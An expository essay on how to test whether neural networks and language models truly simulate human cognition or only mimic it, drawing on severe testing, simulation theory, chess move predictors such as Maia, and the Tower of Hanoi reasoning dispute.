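In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2026) discusses work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, and describes an experiment comparing people with image-recognition networks that were supposed to model human vision. Both learned from labelled examples to sort objects into categories that depended on how the objects' parts were arranged, and both seemed to do equally well. The researchers then kept the parts but changed the arrangement, so that a part once above another was now below it. People stopped putting the object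 in the old category, but the networks continued to do so. The networks had apparently learned which parts were present, which was enough to sort the training examples.

Suppose the subtraction pupil moves to base eight but keeps the same procedure, and so still writes 45 for 52 − 17. A careless surrogate might find the correct base-eight answer, 33, and then add its usual 10 as if 33 were a base-ten number. It would write 43, so the change of base distinguishes it from the pupil. The units-only surrogate still writes 45, so the change doesn't rule it out. A match with the pupil is therefore evidence only against surrogates that would have given a different answer.

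### Why the choice of problems matters more than their number

Testers often respond to an unclear result by collecting more data. The closer the rival hypotheses' predictions are to each other, the more data they need.

Suppose one hypothesis says that the agent will get 30% of the new problems wrong, and the other says 40%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed answers under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. A tester might decide to stop when it reaches 20, meaning that the answers are 20 times as probable under the first. Each wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17. Taking logarithms turns these factors into amounts that add up. If the first hypothesis is true, the average amount per problem is:

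0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = −0.0863 + 0.1079 = 0.0216

To reach a ratio of 20, the tester needs a total of ln 20, or about 2.996. At an average of 0.0216 per answer, that takes about 139 independent answers. By chance, a tester who collected exactly 139 answers would still fall short of 20 about half the time.

Now suppose the hypotheses forecast 10% and 90% errors, and the first is again true. The average amount per problem is:

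0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.758

Dividing 2.996 by 1.758 gives 1.7, so about two answers are enough. The first two answers are both right 81% of the time, which brings the ratio to 9 × 9 = 81. One right and one wrong answer cancel out, so a tester who continues until the ratio passes 20 needs 2.5 answers on average.

Each problem of the second kind gives about as much evidence as eighty of the first. Doubling the sample only doubles the evidence, so an afternoon spent looking for better problems can save months of data collection. If the two hypotheses make the same predictions on all but one problem in fifty, the tester needs fifty times as many problems. If they make the same predictions on every problem, each answer adds ln 1 = 0 to the evidence, and no sample, however large, can tell them apart.

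These amounts are also differences in negative log-likelihood, so a likelihood ratio of 20 means that one predictor's total score, before averaging, is 3.0 better than the other's.

Under the weak form of *severe testing*, the standard that Mayo defends, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. A worksheet of two-digit sums, however long, has no chance of exposing the units-only surrogate. A randomly chosen three-digit sum exposes it about 40% of the time, so ten of them would all miss it only 0.6% of the time.

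Mayo says that Bowers and colleagues argue that many celebrated demonstrations of similarity between people and neural networks fail even the weak standard. In a comment on her page, Bowers makes a similar complaint about Centaur and says that reviewers and editors prefer papers that report similarities. His evidence for this preference comes largely from reviews of his own group's work, so it may not be typical. The standard is also hard to apply, because a tester can work out the chance of exposing a surrogate only if someone has already thought of it. Bowers and colleagues accept that many questions remain about what severity requires in practice.

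### The lottery ticket and the mug

Philosophers of mind have been arguing since the 1990s about a similar test, in which people predict other people's behaviour. According to the *theory theory*, they do this with a largely unconscious body of information about how minds work. According to the *simulation theory*, they use their own minds as a model of the other person's. Stich and Nichols (1992) compared the two as rival accounts in *Folk Psychology*.

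Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, describe simulation as taking one's own decision-making system "off-line". The predictor gives it pretend beliefs and desires that match the target's, lets it reach a decision, and reports that decision as a forecast instead of acting on it. They distinguish this from simulating what someone will believe. A predictor might therefore simulate one stage and use a surrogate, such as a remembered rule, for the next. For example, if Sven thinks that all Italians like pasta and learns that Maria is Italian, a predictor can reason from those premises herself to find what Sven will conclude, then use a remembered rule to forecast what he will do.

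The two accounts differ on whether a predictor should forecast surprising behaviour correctly. If her decision system works like the target's and gets the right pretend inputs, her forecast should be right even when she has no idea why people behave that way. If she relies on a theory that leaves something out, her forecast should be wrong.

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, review two experiments of this kind. The first builds on a 1975 study by Ellen Langer, in which people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for more money to sell it back than people who had received one. Observers watched one of two videotapes of such a sale, identical except that the person chose the ticket in one and received it in the other. Those who saw the person choose did not predict a higher price than those who saw the person receive the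 ticket.

In the second experiment, by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, people forecast their own behaviour. Students examined a mug with their university's logo, imagined owning it, and marked for each of 40 amounts, from 25 cents to 10 dollars, whether they would keep the mug or trade it for the money. They then received a real mug and a real offer. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) report in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* that one group forecast an average of $3.73 and then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no forecast asked for $6.46, so forecasting a low price seems to have lowered the price students later asked for.

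In both results, the agent seems to change while the predictor doesn't, which counts against simulation. But other researchers tried and failed to reproduce Langer's effect. If choosing a ticket makes no difference to sellers, observers who forecast no difference were right, and the videotape experiment is no evidence against simulation. Nichols and colleagues replied that the effect need not be easy to produce, because the sellers in their own study had shown it. The observers came from the same pool of people and saw the whole scene, so if they were simulating the sellers, they argued, they should have predicted the outcome correctly, whatever it was.

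That reply explains why a fair test needs fresh answers from the target instead of a published effect. It also relies entirely on one group of sellers. If the difference in their prices was a fluke, the observers missed nothing. The effect is still in doubt, and Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) list several studies suggesting that such patterns either do not always replicate or have other causes. They add that people who chose a ticket may be reluctant to give it up even if they don't think it is more likely to win. That matters for explaining the sellers' prices, but an observer's simulation only has to get the price right. The mug result is better evidence, because the predictor and target are the same person and people's tendency to overvalue what they own is much better established.

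Defenders of simulation replied that the predictors may have had the wrong pretend inputs. The philosopher Jane Heal described several ways a forecast produced by simulation can still go wrong, and Stich and Nichols sort them by where the error enters. In an *upstream* error, the predictor has a false belief about the target and so starts from the wrong pretend beliefs. In a *midstream* error, she is angry when the target is calm, or searches her memory less thoroughly than the target would. In a *downstream* error, the simulation produces the right decision, but she overrules it because a friend who knows the target expects something else.

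Stich and Nichols accepted all this and admitted that they had been wrong to think a predictor's beliefs could not affect her simulation. But nobody had named a belief or mood that would explain these errors, and Heal agreed that such interference was an unlikely cause. The mug students had been able to examine the mug and only had to imagine owning it, so it is hard to see what they could have got wrong.

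Heal's own explanation was that simulation covers only steps in which one thought leads to another in a rational or intelligible way. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so the higher price isn't rational and simulation should miss it. Stich and Nichols objected that this notion of rationality stretches to fit the results. They cite a well-known question about two travellers, one who misses his flight by 30 minutes and one who misses it by five. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of people picked the second. His extra annoyance seems no more rational than a higher price for a chosen ticket, but people predict it, so Heal's theory has to count it as rational enough. (Stich and Nichols knew of no study that had checked how such travellers really feel, so this example lacks answers from the target.)

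Stich and Nichols proposed dropping rationality from simulation theory and claiming that only some mental processes run on pretend inputs, with experiments to find out which. They recognized that a simulation theorist could then explain any wrong forecast by saying that the process behind it doesn't accept pretend inputs, just as a theory theorist can say that the theory is incomplete. Wrong forecasts alone would therefore no longer be enough to choose between the two accounts. Stich and Nichols suggested studying people whose own decision-making is damaged. If forecasting uses the same system, their forecasts about others should also be impaired, but if it uses a separate theory, those forecasts could be normal.

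When a neural network fails some problems, someone who claims that it simulates people can blame the wording or say that those problems lie outside the range it simulates. Either explanation may be true. A tester can guard against the first by giving the network everything the people saw, and against the second by asking the claimant to state the range in writing before the test.

### When a predictor runs on its own answers

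Many target agents take a series of steps, as in a game or negotiation, where each step depends on the ones before. A tester can show the predictor the target's real history and ask only for the next step. Or the tester can let the predictor choose a step, add it to the history, and continue from there. In the second case, the predictor soon faces a history that the target didn't produce. This is a distribution shift even if the task stays the same, because every history in the predictor's training data came from the target.

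Distribution shift matters partly because of small errors. A predictor that departs from the target's behaviour on 1% of steps, independently each time, will depart at least once in about 63% of 100-step runs. After that, it may be in situations the target would never have reached.

A better predictor would make fewer such errors, but Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe two problems that affect even a perfect one. The first arises when the target knew something that the training data leave out. In their example, a stock trader can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall, and so always profits. A predictor that sees only her trades and profits learns, correctly, that a profit follows whenever she buys. When the predictor itself buys, it lacks her information but still predicts a profit, because it treats its own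 action as evidence of something only she could have seen. Douglas and colleagues call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*. A language model may be making the same mistake when it guesses the author of a research paper and then treats its guess as established fact in the next sentence.

They tested the idea with a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed randomly each time. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, but a small network trained on their games could learn only the ten fixed settings. The gap between the network's expectation of having opened the lock and the truth was 1.39, on a scale where 0 means no gap. It fell to 0.18 after further training on the network's own games, with the failures labelled as failures. Accuracy at finding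 the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training corrected the network's false confidence but gave it no information about the five random settings.

The second problem arises when a user asks the predictor to act like a successful agent. In another game, players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the training players choose at random, 1/4 of games start with a heart and win, and 1/8 win with three diamonds, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart.

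A perfect predictor, asked for a winner's moves, will open with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always add two more diamonds and win if it opened with a diamond. It opens too cautiously because its first move reflects how the training players would have continued, not how it would continue itself. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The request for a winner causes the incoherence. Without that request, a perfect predictor would choose at random, as the players did.

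Douglas and colleagues use small networks and invented games and leave full-scale language models to future work, but the reasoning still affects how to interpret a test. A faithful simulation of the trader's steps would also lose money without her private information, for the same reason that a person's simulation fails when its pretend inputs are wrong. So a predictor that fails when it runs on its own answers isn't necessarily a surrogate. The tester should also check whether it correctly predicts single steps from the target's real history.

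Ezaki and colleagues set out a sequence of such checks. Running their 17 agents for 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model, so they asked whether a statistical model that needs little computation could replace those calls. They fitted one of these surrogates to the GPT model's moves under each of the three descriptions and evaluated all three at four levels. In the table, a "state" is an arrangement of the other agents as one agent sees it.

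| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-block stability | Do the model's answers in one batch predict its answers to the same states in another? | used to choose the type of surrogate |
| In-domain generalization | Can the surrogate predict answers to states left out of its training? | all three surrogates met the criteria |
| Closed-loop support | Are the states that a running population produces close to training states, and do answers to those neighbours agree? | only one surrogate passed |
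| Prospective accuracy | Does the surrogate predict new runs of the language model? | tested for that one only, with mixed results |

The first level repeats the same states in training and test, so it checks only whether the measurements are reproducible. The second level would satisfy most people who ask for "held-out data". All three surrogates passed it, but the training data for two of them did not adequately cover the states that populations produce when they run.

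The surrogate that went furthest also had trouble with those states. It correctly predicted that an agent would stay put when the other agents were arranged symmetrically, but it made the same prediction in some situations where the language model moved. The researchers revised it to distinguish the two cases, froze it, and compared it with 44 new runs. On average, it predicted the agents' moves and final alignment better than before, but some individual measures did not improve.

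Testing of the other two surrogates stopped before the last level, under rules fixed in advance, so nobody knows how they would have done on new runs. All three were fitted statistical models with at most a few dozen numbers as input, and none carried out the language model's steps. Even perfect predictions of the 44 runs would have shown only behavioural equivalence on the states in those runs, not algorithmic fidelity.

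## Do deeper problems expose a surrogate?

Deeper problems are a natural test for a predictor of someone who plans. A chess player who looks only a few moves ahead will avoid a trap that closes immediately but fall into one that closes later. If a predictor simulates her search, it should start predicting her mistakes at the depth where she starts making them, even in positions unlike its training data. A surrogate that relies on surface features of the board may or may not do the same. It is also unclear how well this simple picture of search describes real players.

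### A player with a horizon

Chess programmers count in half-moves, so one player's move and the opponent's reply make two. Suppose a player looks four half-moves ahead. In each puzzle she can take a pawn, but if she does, she loses her queen at a later half-move. That loss is the *refutation*. She leaves the pawn alone if the refutation comes at half-move 2 or 4, and takes it if the refutation comes at half-move 6 or later. A graph of her error rate against the depth of the refutation is therefore a single step.

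Suppose that in the training puzzles, quick refutations always come from an enemy piece near the pawn, and slow ones come when no enemy piece is near it. A surrogate could then learn to predict that she takes the pawn whenever no enemy piece is nearby.

| Puzzle | Refutation at half-move | Enemy piece near the pawn? | Player | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | yes | declines | declines |
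| Training | 6 | no | takes | takes |
| New, much deeper | 10 | no | takes | takes |
| New, a bishop strikes from across the board | 2 | no | declines | takes |
| New, slow trap on a crowded board | 6 | yes | takes | declines |

The much deeper puzzle doesn't distinguish the player from the surrogate, because both take the pawn. The last two puzzles distinguish them, although neither is deeper than the training puzzles. This is because the surface feature no longer goes with the depth of the refutation, as it did in training.

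The training data also has to show where the player's horizon is. If every training refutation came at half-move 2, she would never have made a mistake, and a predictor that searched eight half-moves ahead would match her perfectly. It would then fail on a refutation at half-move 6, because it would find the refutation she misses. Calling that predictor a surrogate would be a mistake, since it follows her procedure but searches too deep.

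Most chess predictors learn from many people at once, which blurs the step. Suppose 20% of a group look two half-moves ahead, 50% look four and 30% look six. Then 20% miss a refutation at half-move 4, 70% miss one at half-move 6, and all miss one at half-move 8. A faithful simulation of the group should reproduce this gradual rise.

### Maia and the trouble with search

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Maia uses the design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but was trained on human games instead. Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess, all between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating was 1525. The tests used 10,000 other games per band, excluding the first ten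 half-moves, which many players memorize, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

Each network predicted human moves best for players rated close to those it was trained on, with a peak accuracy of 51% to 53%. No predictor could get near 100%, because the same person may choose a different move when the same position comes up again.

The study also tested whether weak players differ from strong ones only in how far ahead they look. If so, a shallow search by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, should predict weak players best. Online chess sites already limit Stockfish's search depth to weaken it for human opponents. The versions tested, with depth limits from 1 to 15, matched only 33% to 41% of human moves, and every one of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. The deepest version was the best predictor of even a fairly weak player's moves, although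 it plays far better than that player does.

This is strong evidence against the simplest horizon model, but not against human planning. Stockfish uses rules developed by experts to evaluate the positions it reaches. A weak player considers only a few continuations and misjudges some of them, so limiting Stockfish's search depth would not be enough to reproduce her mistakes.

Search also made Maia worse. Maia's network normally picks a move directly from the position. Adding ten rounds of AlphaZero's tree search, which explores continuations first, lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. More rounds made no further difference.

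*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result with the same networks. This kind of search balances a move's estimated value against its probability under the human-trained network, and a single setting controls the balance. Jacob and colleagues ran 50 rounds of search at several values of this setting and measured how often the search's top choice matched the human move.

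| Players' rating | Maia alone | Best setting | Setting that strays furthest from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The two studies are compatible, since search makes predictions worse when it can stray far from human habits but improves them a little when it stays close. The standard error is about 0.1 points, so the gain of 1.1 points for players rated 1900 is clear, while the gain for those rated 1100 is barely detectable. Jacob and colleagues note that this fits the intuition that stronger players plan more deeply. The gain was even larger when a network predicted the moves of players rated above those it had learned from.

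The Maia network trained on players rated in the 1900s plays well below their level, except in "bullet" games, where players have no time to calculate and rely on intuition. This is what one would expect if the network had captured the players' intuition but not their calculation. The weakest Maia networks seem to play *better* than the people they imitate when the networks always choose the most probable move. Different players make different mistakes, so the most probable move is often sound. A program that plays only its top prediction therefore fails to reproduce many of the players' mistakes, even if its probabilities are accurate.

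### Later predictors

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. The new network was trained on 9.1 billion positions and averaged 53.25% accuracy on the original Maia tests, compared with 51.39% for the best of the earlier networks. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier predictors on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. One of these predictors was Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, the way a language model treats text.

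| Predictor | Sees earlier positions or moves? | Searches? | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | no | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | yes | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | yes | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | yes | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | yes | no | 57.1% |

Search added 0.2 points to Allie, and Maia-3 did better without any search. The history of the game matters more. A player who searched afresh at every turn would have almost no use for that history, because the current position and a few details, such as castling rights, determine which continuations are possible. But people form and follow plans, so their earlier moves help predict the next one.

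The time a player has left also limits how far ahead she can look. *Otter* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the game's history and the clock. It matched 55.23% of moves, compared with 47.61% for a version given only the position. A predictor without the clock lacks information the player had, so its errors under time pressure are weak evidence about whether it simulates her.

None of this shows that people play blitz without calculating, because a network can learn which moves tend to hold up under calculation without calculating them itself. "No search" also means only that the program around the network doesn't search, and there is some evidence that other chess networks work out later moves internally.

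*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) examines the strongest players on Lichess, for whom calculation should matter most. Stockfish uses search to score Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of players' moves that the model matched from 60.1% to 66.1% and improved the negative log-likelihood by 18.5%. Carlson first had to remove accounts that belonged to chess programs or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Those accounts had supplied at least three quarters of the moves at that level, so without this step the target agent would mostly have been a computer.

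The improvement was greatest, at 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top move had a tactical refutation and the human avoided it. Carlson trained matching versions on the same data, with and without the Stockfish scores, and the difference between them suggests that the search caused the improvement. This is the closest result in chess to the pattern a horizon test is meant to detect, because Maia-3 predicts that players will fall into traps they actually see, and adding a search improves the predictions.

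It is weaker evidence about *how far* the players look. When Carlson reran part of the analysis with a deeper Stockfish search, the results hardly changed. Any players who secretly used a program without Lichess catching them would produce the same pattern.

The improvement was under 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4% from 2800 to 2900, 12% from 2900 to 3000, and 22% above 3000. These figures don't establish that calculation starts to matter at 2800, because below that rating Carlson ran Stockfish only on the slower "rapid" games, which make up about 6% of the data for players above 2500. The other games below 2800 had no search results to use, so the small improvement can't show that those players calculate less. Above 2800, every move had a Stockfish score and the rise is real, though part of it may reflect Maia-3 getting worse at ratings where it had few human examples.

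### Blunders and old habits in new positions

Overall accuracy depends mostly on good moves, which are easier to predict, so a test of simulation has to examine mistakes. Tang and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia-2 usually gave the move a person had played a higher probability than the strongest original Maia network did, and its lead was larger for both blunders and lesser errors than for the best moves. Every predictor still did worse as the human's move got worse.

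That is progress on the error distribution, but a blunder can have many causes. The player may have looked too few moves ahead, considered the wrong continuation, forgotten about a bishop, or been in a hurry. An average over all blunders doesn't show whether a predictor starts to fail at a particular depth.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the predictions describe improvement sensibly. If players look further as their ratings rise, and nothing else about them changes, their chance of finding the best move should never drop from one rating to the next. Maia-2's predictions met this condition in 27% of positions, and the original Maia's in only 1%. Part of the difference arises because the original Maia consists of nine separately trained networks, whose random disagreements can break the pattern. The measure uses only the predictions, so it can't show whether real players improve smoothly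 in the same positions.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Maia with Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero and trained without human games, and had the pair play against Stockfish. Whenever the two disagreed, the team played one of their moves at random, so the games soon reached positions Maia would not normally encounter. They then checked 10,000 disagreements for biases that chess writers have described in people.

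Most of the biases were still there. Compared with Leela, Maia more often captured a piece, gave check, castled, or brought out knights, bishops and queens, and it less often moved pieces along the edges of the board. But people are also thought to overlook backward moves, and Maia avoided those no more than Leela did.

This check reassured the researchers, who needed Maia only as a stand-in for a human teammate, but it can't tell a simulation from a surrogate. A surrogate would carry a surface habit, such as a tendency to play captures and checks, into new positions as easily as a simulation would. Because no human played the new positions, the comparison with Leela shows that Maia still differs from a self-taught program mostly in the ways people do, but not that people would have made Maia's moves.

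A rival approach builds the player's reasons into the predictor by hand. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) takes principles from a chess textbook, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and tracks each one during a game with a small program. Simple statistical models then predict moves from the state of these programs. Trained on only 5,000 games, the models scored 80% to 84%, while the reported scores for Maia were 47% to 53%.

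The figures appear to measure different things. The new models predict whether a player would choose a given move, on data in which half the moves had been played by people, so guessing scores 50%. Maia's figures seem to use the usual measure, which requires picking the player's move from all the legal ones. If a yes-or-no model is right 82% of the time on both played and unplayed moves, and a position has 30 legal moves, it will wrongly classify about five of the 29 unplayed moves as ones the player would choose. When Skidanov and colleagues switched to predicting how often players choose each move, they couldn't match Maia.

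The tests also covered only the opening and players rated 1200 to 1600, who tend to follow textbook advice. At that level, few openings are decided by a refutation six half-moves deep. Counting how often a player has moved a pawn may predict her moves well there, but that is no reason to expect it to work in tactical middlegame positions, where these features are least informative about what she will overlook.

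Most of these studies report how often the predictor's first choice was right. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes this practice because it ignores how much people's choices vary. This matters especially near a player's horizon. If 45% of players at some rating fall into a trap and 55% avoid it, a predictor that gives the trap a probability of 0.45 and one that gives it 0.01 get the same accuracy but clearly different negative log-likelihoods.

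### Measuring how far people look

Chess is too complicated for anyone to work out how far ahead a player looked. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues published a study of a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is still hard enough that good players benefit from planning.

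The researchers built a process model that chooses moves with a kind of search people might plausibly use. The model scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then repeatedly extends the continuation that looks most promising and drops those that look much worse than the best. Features are sometimes left out of the count, and the search may stop at any point. By fitting these tendencies to one person's moves, the researchers could estimate how deeply that person plans.

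The estimated depth rose with experience, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app, so experts at four-in-a-row seem to look further ahead than less experienced players. In chess, by contrast, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little further than weaker players, which led many to attribute their advantage to recognizing good moves.

The model's search has no fixed depth, so it may follow one promising continuation for many moves and abandon another after two. If people plan like this, the depth of a refutation only partly determines whether they see it. A deep refutation along an obvious line may be easier to find than a shallow one that starts with an odd-looking move, so a good probe would vary both the depth of the refutation and how obvious its moves look.

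Van Opheusden and colleagues also checked the model against response times and eye movements, which are among the kinds of evidence Pylyshyn wanted. These are more direct evidence of the steps in the player's thinking than her moves are, and a surrogate trained only on moves makes no prediction about where she looks.

In a 2023 follow-up, Ionatan Kuperwajs, Heiko Schütt and Ma trained neural networks on nearly 11 million games of four-in-a-row. The networks had no built-in search, yet the best of them predicted people's moves better than the process model did. The researchers used the disagreements to find what the process model lacked, and added three things to it, including a bias in the opening and changes to how it plans near the end of a game. So the model that predicts moves better can be the one we have less reason to think follows the player's steps. A process model can contain roughly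 the right kind of search and still predict less well because it leaves out a habit unrelated to search.

### When a network runs out of layers

The process model has no fixed limit on how long it can search, but a neural network that outputs a move directly passes each position through a fixed number of layers. Maia-2, for example, has a stack of simpler layers followed by two of the processing blocks used in language models, and it uses the same amount of computation for every position. If each half-move of a search takes at least one layer, a network with 20 layers can't replay a search 40 half-moves deep.

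The number of possible continuations is also a problem. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking at every continuation four half-moves ahead means considering 30^4 = 810,000 of them, and six half-moves ahead means 729 million. People manage by considering only a few. A network might too, but it would have to choose them within the same fixed number of layers.

So if a network of this kind keeps matching a player who sometimes thinks for a very long time, it must be taking a shortcut rather than repeating her steps one after another. Taking a shortcut doesn't mean the network must eventually fail.

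Subtraction shows why deeper problems may not expose a surrogate. Someone who subtracts correctly works from right to left and carries each borrow into the next column, so 64 columns take 64 steps. A quicker way to learn whether a column must lend to its neighbour on the right is to find the nearest column to the right in which the two digits differ. The original column must lend only if the bottom digit is larger there, because columns with equal digits pass a borrow along. A network that can look up that column directly needs the same few layers for 64 columns as for six.

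In the 2022 paper *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied this for machines with a fixed number of states, the kind for which Moore worked out how long a revealing input must be. They proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can always reproduce T steps of such a machine with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T. It works out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring steps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. For 64 steps this takes six rounds, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. For many machines, as for borrowing, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length.

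Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training does produce shortcuts, but the learned shortcuts were brittle. They did worse when the test sequences were longer than the training sequences or had a different mix of symbols. A perfect surrogate is mathematically possible at every length, but training often produces one that works only near its examples. Testing on longer problems is therefore a good way to detect these imperfect surrogates, but it can't detect an exact one.

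Failure is just as ambiguous. Suppose a network replays a player's search, one half-move per layer, and runs out of layers at half-move 20. It will fail on deeper problems, as a surrogate might, even though it carried out her steps up to that point. To tell the cases apart, a tester could look for failures at shallower depths, where the network has enough layers to replay the search.

Letting a language model write out its reasoning relaxes the limit, because the number of steps it can take then depends on how much it may write. The model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes in sequence. A model that writes "if she takes, I check, then the king must move" can continue from that line of play because it is now in the text.

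### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models of this kind on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

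On the easiest puzzles, models that wrote out long reasoning did no better than models that answered directly. They did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the hardest. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Many readers took these results as evidence that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning.

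Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed the AI model Claude Opus as its first author. It argued that some models had stopped, and said they were stopping, because the full list of moves would be too long. It also pointed out that another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river in a three-seat boat, has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had counted those cases as failures. In the reply's own test, models did well when asked to write a short program that prints the solution to a 15-disk tower instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Lawsen later wrote that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the impossible river crossings were a real flaw in the Apple team's test.

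A group of Spanish researchers reran both puzzles in July 2025. When they used only solvable river crossings, the model they tested could handle more than 100 pairs. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it could give its answer a few moves at a time. The limit on output therefore explains only part of the collapse.

Much of the rest may be ordinary slips. If a solver gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently, it completes seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. Its success rate falls steeply even though the solver itself doesn't change, and a tester could easily mistake this drop for a search horizon. To tell the two apart, the tester has to look at where in the sequence the first mistake comes. Independent slips can come anywhere, while a solver with a limited search should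 fail at moves whose purpose lies too far ahead.

In November 2025, researchers showed how much it can help to catch slips. They split a 20-disk tower into single moves, asked a language model for each move separately, and chose each one by a vote among several answers. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This reveals little about what one model can do unaided, and the models in the original study are now long out of date. But it shows that the 2025 collapse was not a fixed limit on systems built from such models.

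The bigger problem for judging simulation is that nobody in this dispute compared the models with a target agent. A person reciting 1,023 moves from memory would probably make mistakes too, so a model that made none would simulate that person poorly.

### Strong models that play weak

A model trained on the work of both experts and beginners often has to predict a solver weaker than itself. Users ask for this directly when they tell a language model to pretend it doesn't know much trigonometry, and teachers would like to practise on simulated pupils. Studies suggest that language models may still reason like experts when they simulate novices.

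In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Maia-2 has less information about a position when told that the player is weak, or uses the same information differently. They collected over a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder when told that the player is weak, and the best move when told that she is strong.

They first trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from Maia-2's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the player rating Maia-2 was given. So when Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will overlook a threat, the classifiers can usually still detect that threat in its internal activity.

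Next, they retrained only the last layer, which turns that activity into a choice of move. On positions the new layer had not seen, the network set to the lowest ratings found the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. Training the layer only on activity from the highest rating setting gave most of this improvement at the lower settings. The network's activity at those settings therefore already contained the information needed for the better move.

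The earlier Maia-2 study seems to conflict with this. Tang and colleagues used similar classifiers to recover Stockfish's assessment of who stands better, and the classifiers were less accurate at low ratings than at high ones. The two results can both be true, because whether a queen is under attack depends only on the current board, while who is winning often depends on what happens several moves later. Tang and colleagues also found that the assessment was easier to recover before the player's rating was incorporated than after, and suggested that the network might be adjusting for human imperfection. The subtraction surrogate works in the same order, first computing the better answer and then making it worse.

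This evidence still doesn't establish that Maia-2 is a surrogate. Weak players often know what a threat is but miss one, then realize it a move later. Some may see the threat and misjudge how serious it is, and a faithful simulation of those players should represent the threat and fail to act on it. Jiao and colleagues measured what the network represents but didn't test what beginners notice. They also chose only positions that Maia-2 solves at its highest setting, so their result doesn't extend to refutations that are too deep for the network at any setting. To find out whether the network makes mistakes for the same reasons as the players, someone would have to show players rated 1100 the same positions and ask them, before they move, which of their pieces are in danger.

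## Do altered rules expose a surrogate?

Testers can keep the puzzle small and change a rule, instead of making the puzzle deeper under the same rules. If the model then fails, the length of the problem can't be the reason.

A noughts-and-crosses player looks one move ahead. When two of her noughts stand in a row with a gap beside them, she sees that filling the gap wins, and fills it. A look-ahead predictor of her play represents the rule "three in a row wins" separately from her method of checking one move ahead, while a gap-filling predictor has learned only that she fills such gaps. The two predictors agree about these positions in ordinary games.

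Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. The look-ahead predictor can substitute the new rule, keep her method, and predict that she will leave the gap open. The gap-filler stored the rule and her response together, so it has no separate rule to replace, and it predicts that she will fill the gap and lose.

Experimenters also change the wording of a task or its starting position, and they sometimes describe all three as new rules.

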